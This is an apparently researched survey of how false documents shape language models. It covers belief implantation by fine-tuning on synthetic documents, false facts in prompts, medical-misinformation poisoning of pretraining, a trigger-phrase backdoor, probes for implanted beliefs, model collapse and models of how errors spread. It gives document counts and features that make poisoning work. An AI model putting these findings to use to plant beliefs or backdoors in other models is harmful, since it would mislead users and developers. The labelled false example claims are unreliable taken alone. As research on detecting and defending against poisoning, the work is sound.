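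- Earlier events that did not happen, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

Most pseudo-scholarship probably resembles the claim about Roman concrete. It sounds technical, and a reader needs some knowledge to see what is wrong with it. An invented disease is also like the recent events in that nothing in the model's earlier training contradicts it.

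### How many documents it took

Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The model typically began to favor the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens at an average of about 500 tokens per document. By 10,000 documents, the model usually gave the false answer to direct questions about the subtle claims and the earlier events. Beyond that, more documents still made it more likely to favor the egregious claims. They had the same effect for all claims on a harder test, which gave the model detailed descriptions of both the true and the false version.

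Plausibility made a large difference to how well the false claims took hold. Before any training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most of their measures, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims.

When the number of training steps stayed the same, repeating a smaller set of documents taught the model plausible claims about as well as training on 40,000 different ones. Repetition worked less well for egregious claims. For one false claim about software engineering, the model gave false answers to open questions 80% of the time after seeing 40,000 documents once, but 50% of the time after seeing 2,000 documents many times.

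Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different instructions used to generate them. When all 40,000 were paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions with the false claim about as often as when the documents were more varied, but it was much less likely to apply the claim to related problems. Paper mills reuse their text, so their output may be better at teaching a model to repeat a false term than to reason from it.

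They also started from a set of poor documents, with contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and improved one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent and stating the claim more directly both helped a lot, while making them more realistic mattered much less. Crude papers that all repeat the same definition of a term could therefore have more effect than polished papers that each define it differently.

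### How deep the implanted facts went

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in the ordinary way. In one example, they taught a model that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests mentions the false fact, but the temperature affects all of them. Except with the egregious claims, models trained on synthetic documents used the false fact in the practical tasks at a high rate, and it often affected the less directly related estimates too.

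The researchers also tested whether the models would abandon the false claim when challenged. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles lowered the rate of false answers only slightly. In four-turn debates, a second model pointed out the contradictions that the claim caused, and the trained model often argued back with supporting details from its training documents. Another model, Qwen3-32B, had up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically about the question, but the extra thinking produced no consistent change.

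Egregious claims were less stable. A model that had learned the false law of gravity reached the fourth depth when it used the law to solve physics problems, but failed at the third when it was asked to find the error in a text and could identify the law as wrong.

The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. For most claims outside the egregious group, the probe classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to separate them. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, but they missed all the false events set after the training data ended and three of the five set earlier.

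That result is discouraging for anyone hoping to find spurious concepts by inspecting a model, since the plausible ones were the hardest to find. Where the probes did succeed, they may have detected wording rather than disbelief, because the synthetic documents contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does.

Even a lot of text does not always change how a model learns later. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, set in a world where experts consider reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) helpful for making AI safe. This was meant to stop later training on reward hacking from making the model misbehave more widely, but it failed. A model can evidently learn to answer questions with a claim without using that claim to interpret new experience.

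### False facts in a prompt

A false paper can also reach a model through its prompt, for example when a chatbot looks up a page. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) compared this route with training. They put false facts into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. When an ordinary Qwen3-8B model went along with such a fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. A model trained on 10,000 documents about the fact presented it as its own knowledge.

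They then tried to make a single model treat anything in a "facts" tag as true. They trained it on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, the model answered as if the fact were true 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. It still abandoned a fact more easily when challenged than models trained on a single fact did.

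Sutradhar and Roger found evidence in models' internal activity that reading a falsehood differs from having learned it. They translated the activity in the middle layers into words and counted how many of the top ten were words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The count averaged 0.53 just after the original model had read a false fact and 0.007 after a true one. In models trained on the false fact, it averaged 0.006. This method probably can't expose an invented disease, because it detects conflicts with what the model already knows.

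Their sample answers also show how readily these models add detail. One model was told in its prompt about a "Wicksell–Haberler Theorem" of 1929, which does not exist. It credited the theorem to the economist Gustav Cassel, placed it in a 1931 handbook of monetary policy and said the 1944 Bretton Woods conference had reaffirmed it. Another said the "Steinmann thermal compression effect", also fictitious, was named after Hermann Steinmann. A model's naming a discoverer is therefore evidence that it was trained on the false paper only if the name matches the one in that paper.

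### False medical text in pretraining

All of these experiments modify an already trained model with a small, concentrated set of documents. A study by Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) is closer to how models encounter pseudo-scholarship. They trained models from scratch on The Pile, a public corpus, after replacing a small share of it with AI-generated articles containing medical misinformation. Reviewers judged whether the models' medical text was harmful.

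In one run, researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost about $5 to generate. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The altered models did as well as the unaltered ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem. Checking the models' output against a structured database of medical relationships caught about 92% of the harmful content.

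The experiment shows that false text can affect a model even when it is a tiny part of the corpus and appears alongside true text on the same subject. It does not show that the model came to treat a particular false claim as established, because the reviewers counted harmful statements without testing whether the model defended them or reasoned from them. The articles were also a deliberate attack on one subject, whereas the false papers in a real corpus are mostly about unrelated subjects.

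Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that 250 documents were enough to make models of various sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models learned a reaction to a rare string, not a belief about the world that they could apply in other contexts.

### Two thousand documents and two dozen papers

At the lower end of its range, *Believe It or Not* used 2,000 synthetic documents of 500 tokens each, or 1 million tokens. That is about 90 times as many documents as the 22 papers Snoswell and colleagues found containing "vegetative electron microscopy". Assuming 8,000 tokens per paper, the 22 papers total 176,000 tokens, so the experiment used about six times as many tokens. But most of the synthetic documents are about the false claim throughout, while the papers are about wastewater, cellulose and other subjects. If each paper uses the phrase three times, it appears 66 times in total.

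The concentration of false documents differs far more. They made up about half of the fine-tuning data, while the full text of 22 papers would make up about 3 in every 100 million tokens of a 6-trillion-token corpus like the one for Olmo 3.

| Case | False documents | Share of the training text | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted facts, Slocum and colleagues | 2,000 to 10,000 before most took hold | About half | Asserted plausible claims |
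| Vaccine misinformation, Alber and colleagues | 2,000 | 0.001% | Wrote somewhat more harmful text |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" in GPT-3 | Probably a handful of papers and scans | Unknown, but far smaller | Completed the phrase |

Two dozen papers are far less text than was used to implant facts, so they are unlikely to lead a model to plan experiments around vegetative electron microscopy, particularly since it has also been trained on thousands of accurate descriptions of electron microscopes. They could still be enough for the model to recall the phrase. GPT-3 completed it after training on even fewer documents that contained it, and Niimi's results for references also suggest that recall needs far less text than the implanted facts did.

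The range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents applies to particular models, particular claims and one training method, so it isn't a general threshold for getting a model to assert a false claim. Slocum and colleagues mostly tried to replace answers the model already had. A new name for a new disease has no existing answer to replace, so it might need fewer documents. Forgetting increases the number needed, because pretraining spreads the exposures out and the model can forget a fact between them.

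It is also unclear whether the number of false documents matters more than their share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed for their trigger stayed nearly constant as models and corpora grew. If false claims work the same way, 2,000 documents would be as dangerous in a corpus of 6 trillion tokens as in one of 100 billion. If the share matters instead, an attacker would need 60 times as many in the larger corpus, or 120,000 documents. The result for triggers may not carry over, because a false claim, unlike a trigger, has to compete with other text.

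### When false documents agree

Whether a model learns a false claim may depend as much on the claims that compete with it as on how often it occurs. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

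Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong))

A model that reproduced how often each solution occurred would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models (86 million parameters) scored 59%, and the smaller ones did not favor the correct solutions. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, every model scored a little under 50%, mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

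More common tests make models look better at this than they are, because they compare the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. If a model puts 50% of its probability on the correct answer and 5% on each of ten wrong ones, the correct answer is more probable in every comparison, although the model is just as likely to be wrong as right. The same 86-million-parameter model scored 87% on such a test.

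The results suggest that training partly filters out scattered errors but not organized ones. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct share fell below 50% when the false answers followed a pattern that the model could learn. The one exception was a single false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication, which training did partly filter out. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception.

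By this reasoning, hallucinated references should be among the less durable fabrications. Their details vary from one paper to the next, as they did for the nonexistent article attributed to Ben Williamson, so they partly cancel out. An invented disease with a fixed name and a fixed list of symptoms is more dangerous. But this reasoning rests on toy problems for which the corpus contained correct and wrong solutions equally often, and an invented disease may have no correct counterpart.

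### Effects on everything else

Training on false documents can also change how a model handles terms that the documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether various things were "real or fictional" and measured the probability of each word. For invented entities such as the mineral "orrenite" and the "Ondari River", the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008. The average was 0.343 in 25 models each trained on documents about one false fact, although none of those documents were about the Ondari River.

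The models had mainly become more willing to accept unfamiliar names. They still classified real things as real, and they gave famous fictional entities such as Hogwarts only a 0.063 chance of being real. If pseudo-scholarship had the same effect in pretraining, models would become more likely to accept invented terms in general, and nobody could trace that tendency to a particular paper. But these models trained on 10,000 documents about a single falsehood, so a few false papers in a huge corpus seem unlikely to have a comparable effect.

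The finding also complicates the test for recognition, which compares a false term from the documents with made-up terms that nobody published. If training on false documents makes the model accept the unpublished terms too, the test can show little difference even though the training changed the model. Comparing the model with one that never saw the false documents avoids this problem.

Some of the damage may come from unfamiliar facts in general, whether or not they are false. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made up biographies that gave each person a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first trained a small model on some of these biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions. In some versions, every question about one attribute, such as the university, concerned people who were new to the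 model.

Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people the model had already learned about, and accuracy on questions about the real world fell too. The model had begun to attend less to the name in the question. Mixing in familiar people limited the damage, and adding a few at the end of training undid much of it. A large corpus contains many familiar facts, which should protect a general model. A specialist model fine-tuned on a narrow field in which most papers were fabricated would be at greater risk.

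### The recovered stock character

Slocum and colleagues implanted something they had not intended. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, examined smaller models from the same project, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, to see what an outsider could recover from them. They gave each model almost nothing to continue, such as the single word "The", and exaggerated the difference between the model before and after fine-tuning. The score for each possible next token is

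(1 + β) · log p(after) − β · log p(before)

Suppose a name has a probability of 0.002 before fine-tuning and 0.04 after, while a common word has a probability of 0.2 both times. In ordinary sampling after fine-tuning, the name is a fifth as likely as the word. With β = 1, the value they used, the formula gives 0.04² / 0.002 = 0.8 for the name and 0.2² / 0.2 = 0.2 for the word, so the name becomes four times as likely as the word.

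The generated texts contained many of the implanted facts, including details such as drug names and vote counts. They also repeatedly mentioned "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", a stock character of the model that wrote the training documents. The table compares how often she appeared in the training documents and in 200 generated texts on each subject.

| Subject of the false documents | Training documents that name her | Generated texts that name her |
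|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code review in software companies | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| A vote on abortion in Kansas | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

The first four rows fit a simple explanation, that the models learned about her along with the facts. The figure 47% also appeared in three unrelated subjects, presumably because the generator tends to repeat it too. This matters for pseudo-scholarship because a fabricated paper also contains incidental details, such as author names, institutions and round numbers, and a model can learn them without distinguishing them from the main claim.

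The cake models don't fit this pattern, because they named Elena Rodriguez in about half of the generated texts although hardly any of their documents mention her. The original models may already have had some tendency to give an invented expert that name, and fine-tuning may have taught them to quote experts more often. The formula would not remove the name, because it leaves a token's probability unchanged if fine-tuning did not change it. If so, part of the effect in the other four subjects could have the same cause. Replacing her name in the documents with an unusual one and repeating the training would settle the question.

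Her name has also appeared outside the laboratory. Brzozowski and Chung began their study of Zenodo and other sites after searching the web for her, and found her listed on ResearchGate as a co-author of "Marcus Chen". A developer who collects that site's papers as training data could therefore teach her name to another model.

### Do models learn to discount unreliable sources?

A person who reads that a claim comes from a discredited journal can set it aside. A language model could learn to do something similar, if a source's earlier statements had turned out to be useless for predicting other text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that this can happen in fine-tuning. They worked in two stages:

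1. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition started with one of two tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second tag never did.
2. They trained the model on new definitions with both tags, but without any questions and answers, and then tested it on the new aliases.

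The model answered more questions correctly about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned to take in more from the reliable source than from the other. The difference was small, first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, and grew in larger models. On a test that asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better when definitions had a brand-new tag than when they had the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained.

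Slocum and colleagues found little evidence of a similar effect in more natural text. They rewrote their false documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, fictional or absent, but this made no difference to how well the model learned the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened learning on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. The two studies are compatible because Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a perfectly consistent tag in a small dataset, while Slocum and colleagues relied on what the model had learned about credibility in ordinary pretraining.

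Ordinary pretraining makes it hard for a model to learn about credibility. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that developers usually train models on a mixture of documents without any information about where each came from. A model then has to judge a source mainly by its style, which is the feature a language model can imitate most easily.

Developers can add the missing information about a document's source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the web address in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. Models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters improved consistently. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source, not from the meaning of the address. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a drawback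 in experiments with artificial languages, where the extra information helped with long prompts but not with short ones. Neither study tested whether the models absorbed fewer falsehoods.

Source labels would probably help most with content farms, whose pages often conflict with more reliable text. They could make a model more likely to learn false claims from a fabricated arXiv paper, because it would carry the same label as many sound papers. A label also can't help unless other training text shows how reliable the source is. In the tag experiment, the questions and answers showed which definitions were wrong, but hardly any text corrects an invented technical term.

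Models are somewhat better, though still unreliable, at weighing sources they can see in a prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting statements and found that the models preferred statements from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse the preference. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told two models that a predictor was right 0% of the time, and both still shifted toward its answer when they should have shifted away from it. A warning next to a false claim may therefore be less effective than its author hopes, at least in a prompt. This may be relevant to the bixonimania preprints, which stated plainly that they were made up.

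### The missing controlled experiment

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of two models that differ only in whether their pretraining corpus included AI-written papers, though a company could have run one privately. Claims about how such papers have affected current models therefore rely on evidence from single phrases, fine-tuning and deliberate attacks. Alber and colleagues came closest by training models with and without false text, but they wrote that text for the experiment. Krestnikov's corpora are even more tightly controlled, but they contain school mathematics.

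Researchers could train one model on an open corpus such as Dolma 3 and another on the same corpus with the AI-written papers removed. A difference between the two models would be hard to interpret, because removing those papers would also remove some good and recent science, so the cause could be missing knowledge instead of missing falsehoods. Replacing each removed paper with a human-written one on the same subject and from the same year would reduce the problem, though there may not be enough human-written papers from recent years.

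A more informative version would add false papers instead of removing real ones. Researchers could invent several hundred terms, write papers about them, and add 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 papers per term to the corpus, spread out as real papers would be. The definition would stay the same across papers for some terms and vary for others, and some terms would also have an article exposing them as false. Researchers would keep other invented terms out of the corpus for comparison. Comparing the model with a second one trained without any of the papers would show whether the first had become more likely to accept invented terms in general.

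One pair of models could then provide a curve for each of the four depths, from completing the phrase to reasoning from it. The curves would probably differ with model size, so researchers would need several pairs, and training even one large model from scratch is expensive. They could start more cheaply by resuming training from a partly trained open model, as Chang and colleagues did, but that would cover only part of pretraining.

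## Whether errors grow or fade over successive models

People publish text that they wrote with one model, and developers train the next model on some of it. An invented term could become more common with each round of this loop, or it could disappear. Most research on the loop concerns model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose rare content and write worse text. That research mainly explains what models lose, so it only partly answers whether invented terms spread or disappear.

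### Training on copies of copies

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made model collapse widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles and had it generate a new dataset of the same size. They then trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process. When prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, with some errors, while the model from generation 9 wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

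A model in early collapse loses rare content, and by late collapse its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. Shumailov and colleagues trace most of the loss to sampling, since a finite sample can miss rare things by chance. Imperfect training methods and models with too few parameters add further errors.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the sampling problem with a die. Ten rolls of a fair die contain no 2 about 16% of the time. If someone then reweights the die to match those ten rolls, it can never show a 2 again.

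The same arithmetic applies to words. If a term makes up a share p of all terms, a sample of n terms contains no instance of it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a term has a share of one in a million, the chance that it is absent from a sample of a million terms is about 37%, even though its expected count is one. In a sample of five million terms, the chance is 0.7%. If the next model reproduces the sample's frequencies exactly, a missing term has a probability of zero and cannot return, while a surviving term can still be lost in a later sample. With a million terms sampled per generation, about 73% of such terms disappear within five generations and 84% within ten.

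Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained very simple models, which predict each word from the two before it, first on a book by Darwin or Melville and then on their own output for 12 generations. A calculation from word frequencies alone predicted the share of rare words left in the training text to within three percentage points at every stage. Meta's OPT-125m kept more rare words than predicted, probably because every generation started again from the model's original parameters.

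The formula applies equally to true and false terms. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is extremely rare, so resampling should remove it about as easily as the name of an obscure real mineral. A false term spreads only if something makes it more common than plain copying would, such as authors who reuse it or models that keep inventing it.

Shumailov and colleagues also found that later generations wrote text that the first model would never have produced. This finding is closer to the problem of false terms, but it shows only that models add new errors in each generation. It doesn't show that any particular error becomes more common.

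### Adding new data to old data

In most of these experiments, each generation's output replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers usually keep old data and add to it. They trained a series of small language models on TinyStories, a set of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. When each model's output replaced the previous dataset, the next model predicted held-out stories less well. When they added the output to all the earlier data, later models did as well as the first or better.

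They also proved a version of this for a simple statistical model. If new data replace old data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the error added in round i is proportional to 1/i², so the total stays below 1.65 times the first round's error, however many rounds there are. Language models trained on growing but fully synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly, so having more data explains only part of the benefit.

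Le's experiment with the simple word models shows how much even a partial supply of human text helps preserve rare words. The table gives the share of rare words still present in the training text after 12 generations.

| Text used to train each new generation | Darwin | Melville |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% | 18% |
| 10% new human text | 49% | 47% |
| 30% new human text | 75% | 73% |
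| 50% new human text | 86% | 87% |
| All earlier text, with the new output added | 100% | 100% |

Some results are less reassuring. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests with pictures of faces, models lost details such as glasses even when the data accumulated. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes that some researchers think accumulation only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

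These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "collapse" to mean different things. Error can stay below a fixed limit, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, and still stop falling, as in the proof. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, including the disappearance of rare real data and the appearance of made-up data. They argue that the most alarming predictions depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers throw away old data, but they take the loss of rare content seriously. Two of them also worked on the 2024 reply, so the critique isn't fully independent of it.

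Later work looks at many models that learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes that collapse depends on whether a model's data come, directly or through other models, from an unstable source. A model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing if a stable model wrote the text. Using several source models may also help. In GPT-2 experiments, *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) found a modest benefit when all the training text was synthetic and none when half of it was.

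Filters can worsen the loss of rare words. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's output that the model rated most probable, 5% of the rare words survived ten generations, compared with 57% when the half to discard was chosen at random. With the simple word models, a filter that favored rare words saved more of them, but it also kept the errors around them, and the models predicted human text less well.

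A corpus that never discards a document keeps the names of obscure minerals, but it also keeps every paper that mentions the false term "vegetative electron microscopy." As the corpus grows, those papers become a smaller share of it unless people or models write new ones.

### A simple model of spread

As a hypothetical illustration, suppose that each document with a false term leads, on average, to r new documents that use it, through some combination of copying, search and training. If the term starts in m documents, the k-th round of reuse adds m · rᵏ more. Each round is smaller than the last if r is below 1, and the total number of documents approaches m / (1 − r), but each round is larger if r is above 1.

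Snoswell and colleagues found 22 papers with the microscopy phrase. Starting from those 22, the total levels off at 44 if r is 0.5 and at 110 if r is 0.8. If r is 1.2, the tenth round alone adds about 136 documents. A modest change in people's habits could therefore have a large effect when r is close to 1.

Chance also affects whether a term survives, especially at the start. If the number of new documents varies randomly around the average, following a Poisson distribution, a term that starts in a single document has a 69% chance of dying out even at r = 1.2. If it starts in 22 documents that spread independently, the chance is about 1 in 4,000. A paper mill that prints the same phrase in a batch of papers gets it past the stage at which most new terms disappear. The resampling calculation above is the case in which r is exactly 1 and the term starts with one expected use.

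A false term can also persist when r is below 1 if models keep inventing it independently. If they invent it i times per round, the number of new documents per round settles at i / (1 − r). With five inventions per round and an r of 0.5, it settles at ten. This may describe the nonexistent article credited to Williamson, since its title is predictable for an article by him. A better model or a tool that checks references would prevent new inventions, but correcting the existing papers would not.

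r is not constant. Researchers needed thousands of documents to implant most false claims, so training probably adds almost nothing to r for a term that appears in only two dozen papers. It could add much more once the term is common. If so, a false term would first have to spread through people and search engines before training could contribute much to its spread.

### What is known about r

Nobody has measured r for any false term, but there is evidence about some of the steps.

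| Step | Raises r | Lowers r | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Moderators and editors who don't check references | Rejection, bans and limits on submissions | Most nonexistent citations pass arXiv's moderation, according to Zhao and colleagues |
| Copying by authors | Database records for works that don't exist | Tools that look up each reference | Individual cases, but no general rate |
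| Search | Rankings that favor machine-written text | Articles that expose the error | Tests of ranking programs, without false papers |
| Rewriting by models | Articles that repeat a false detail cautiously | Articles that leave it out or reject it | A simulation with four models |
| Collection and filtering | Open repositories and filters that judge style | Removal of retracted papers | No survival rate for fabricated papers |
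| Learning | Many documents that agree | Few documents, far apart | Experiments with implanted claims |

The lack of a general rate for how often false references are copied undermines some predictions of runaway growth. The first version of İlter's audit projected that errors would keep increasing with each generation of survey papers. After correcting the fabrication rate, İlter dropped those projections and called the copying of false references an open question. Many false references combine a title, authors and an identifier that no real work shares, so researchers could trace copies by searching for the same combination.

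Some search programs tend to rank machine-written text above human-written text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested such programs on human-written passages mixed with versions that a language model had reworded without changing the meaning. Before training on a standard set of search queries, one program ranked the right human passage first for 27.7% of scientific claims and the right machine version first for 22.7%. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Every program tested favored machine text after training on this set, while programs without that training did not consistently favor either kind. If the search tools behind chatbots have the same bias, a machine-written false paper could be more likely to reach a user than a human-written correction, though the experiment did not include false passages.

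A model can also pass on a false claim without endorsing it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write short articles from a mixture of reports, with three false reports for every true one. In one version, some of the models' earlier articles replaced outside reports. By the last round, 92 of 96 articles in this version contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of 96 in the version without replacement. But only 14 endorsed it, compared with 22. The models had instead attributed claims to others, writing for example that most community posts placed a NASA briefing in Houston.

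The increase in false claims is weaker evidence than it appears, because six of the seven additional articles came from one model, Kimi-K2.6. The fall in endorsement also varied between models. Liu then removed the false detail from earlier articles where a cautious edit was possible. For the 12 main claims, this made little difference to what the models wrote next, because the other reports still contained the false detail. By the same logic, taking down one false preprint may have little effect if a journal article and several web pages repeat its content.

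Wang has published a more elaborate model of spread, borrowed from the study of epidemics. It treats corpora and AI models as two populations that infect each other. The counterpart of r is

R₀ = √( β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)) )

Here β_D is the rate at which models contaminate corpora, and β_M is the rate at which corpora contaminate models. The γ terms are the rates at which people clean corpora and retrain models, and the μ terms are the rates at which corpora and models go out of use. Wang's three scenarios give values of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63, all above the threshold of 1.

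Wang calls the inputs illustrative, and some are little more than guesses. For example, Wang sets the cleaning rate for corpora by assuming that detectors catch 85% of machine text and that about 12% of platforms use them. A corpus counts as infected when it has enough machine text to harm a language model, whether or not the text is false. Visokay and colleagues found that machine text is spreading, but it could spread widely while most individual false terms disappear. In Wang's model, detecting and removing contaminated data affects R₀ more than any other factor.

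Whether users check AI answers could also have a large effect. Le's paper includes a mathematical model of people who can either research a fact or ask an AI. If research uses up 30% of the value of a right answer, people rely on the AI until its accuracy settles at 70%. If they can also check the AI's answers, and checking uses up 5%, accuracy settles at about 93%, because the people who check also write correct text for the next AI to learn from. Le has not tested this with real users.

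### Correction by post-training and search

Developers can correct some errors in post-training. They can train a model on the right answer to a particular question, but only if they know about the error. Teaching the model to admit ignorance helps even with terms that nobody has reported. Habits can also change from one version to the next. For example, newer Claude models use the name "Elena Vasquez" less often.

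A chatbot with web search can correct a false term without further training if it finds an article that exposes the term as false. This should now work for bixonimania, which has been widely debunked. It can't work for a false reference that nobody has noticed, and most such errors will never have an article about them.

### What models know about retractions

People often overlook retractions, the most formal correction a journal can make. *Slaying the Undead* (Joëts and Mignon, 2025) studies 25,480 retracted articles and describes how such work continues to attract citations. Language models also fail to take retractions into account.

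In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (April 2026), Thelwall gave three publicly downloadable models, running without web search, the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles. Journals had retracted them all before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He chose articles that had received a lot of attention on social media, so the models had a good chance of having seen news of the retractions.

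| Model | Identified as retracted | Described as not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19 (12%) | 88% |

All three models correctly identified the same 14 articles, when chance would have produced about one at most. Yet the reasons they gave were usually wrong. For example, Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data and results that others could not reproduce. The official notice instead said that the paper misrepresented the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

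Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 articles that had not been retracted. They wrongly called an article retracted 55 times when given the full text and 28 times when given only the title and abstract. This is a very low rate, though in almost 47,000 full-text cases the models gave no answer or one in a format his program couldn't read. A model that always answered "no" would have made no errors here, so the result mainly shows that these models rarely label unretracted articles as retracted.

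When models made things up, the results could be very convincing. One model produced a complete retraction notice for a sound article, with the wrong journal and a list of papers the authors had supposedly plagiarized. If someone published that notice, it would be pseudo-scholarship.

The test may underestimate how much the models learned about retractions. They often answered that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they relied on the prompt instead of their training. A differently worded question might get better answers. But users who ask about a medical finding are unlikely to mention retractions, so information that a model fails to use even when asked directly offers them little protection.

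The models couldn't make up for this by judging the articles themselves. Thelwall asked them whether the published articles contained clear methodological errors. Depending on the journal, DeepSeek R1 answered yes for 58% to 86% of the articles where it gave a clear answer, and Gemma 3 for 97% or more. Checking a retraction database is more reliable, and a chatbot with web search can do this if its developer or user tells it to.

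### The millipede preprint

A preprint server can remove a false paper, but the author can post it elsewhere. In June 2023, a review of African millipedes appeared on Preprints.org. Henrik Enghoff, a millipede researcher in Copenhagen, learned from an automatic email that the review had cited him, and found that some of the works listed under his name did not exist. The server took the preprint down and blacklisted its authors. The corresponding author reportedly admitted using ChatGPT.

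On August 25, he posted a new version of the preprint on another server, Research Square, according to Retraction Watch's *Withdrawn AI-written preprint on millipedes resurfaces, causing alarm*. He had deleted the invented works by Enghoff, but most of the remaining references were fictitious. Research Square told Retraction Watch that its system for flagging retracted work was under repair. Its website showed that the *International Journal of Tropical Insect Science* was reviewing the paper.

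The author removed the false references that a living expert had complained about but kept others that nobody had challenged. Correcting a paper this way can make it harder to recognize as false. Leif Moritz, another millipede researcher, was especially concerned that many of the invented titles made millipedes look like worse crop pests than they are. A model trained on the reference list could learn that exaggeration even if it memorized none of the titles.

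Removing a paper from a server also doesn't delete copies that crawlers have already stored. As with OpenAI's withdrawn mathematics papers, those copies would carry no notice of the removal.

### Removing a claim from a trained model

A developer who knows about a false document can easily delete it from a corpus. Paraphrases are harder to find, but each is still a separate piece of text that can be deleted. Deleting the document does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Training on each document slightly adjusts a very large number of parameters, which also help the model predict text about other subjects, so the model has no separate piece to delete.

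Retraining the model without the document is the most thorough solution, but it is far too expensive to do for every false term. Training the existing model further on corrections is cheaper, but the model may then answer the questions in the new training data correctly and still use the false claim in another context. Developers can't test every context, and training too hard against one claim can damage related true knowledge. Thelwall notes that researchers can sometimes locate a particular fact inside a model, so more precise editing may be possible for some claims.

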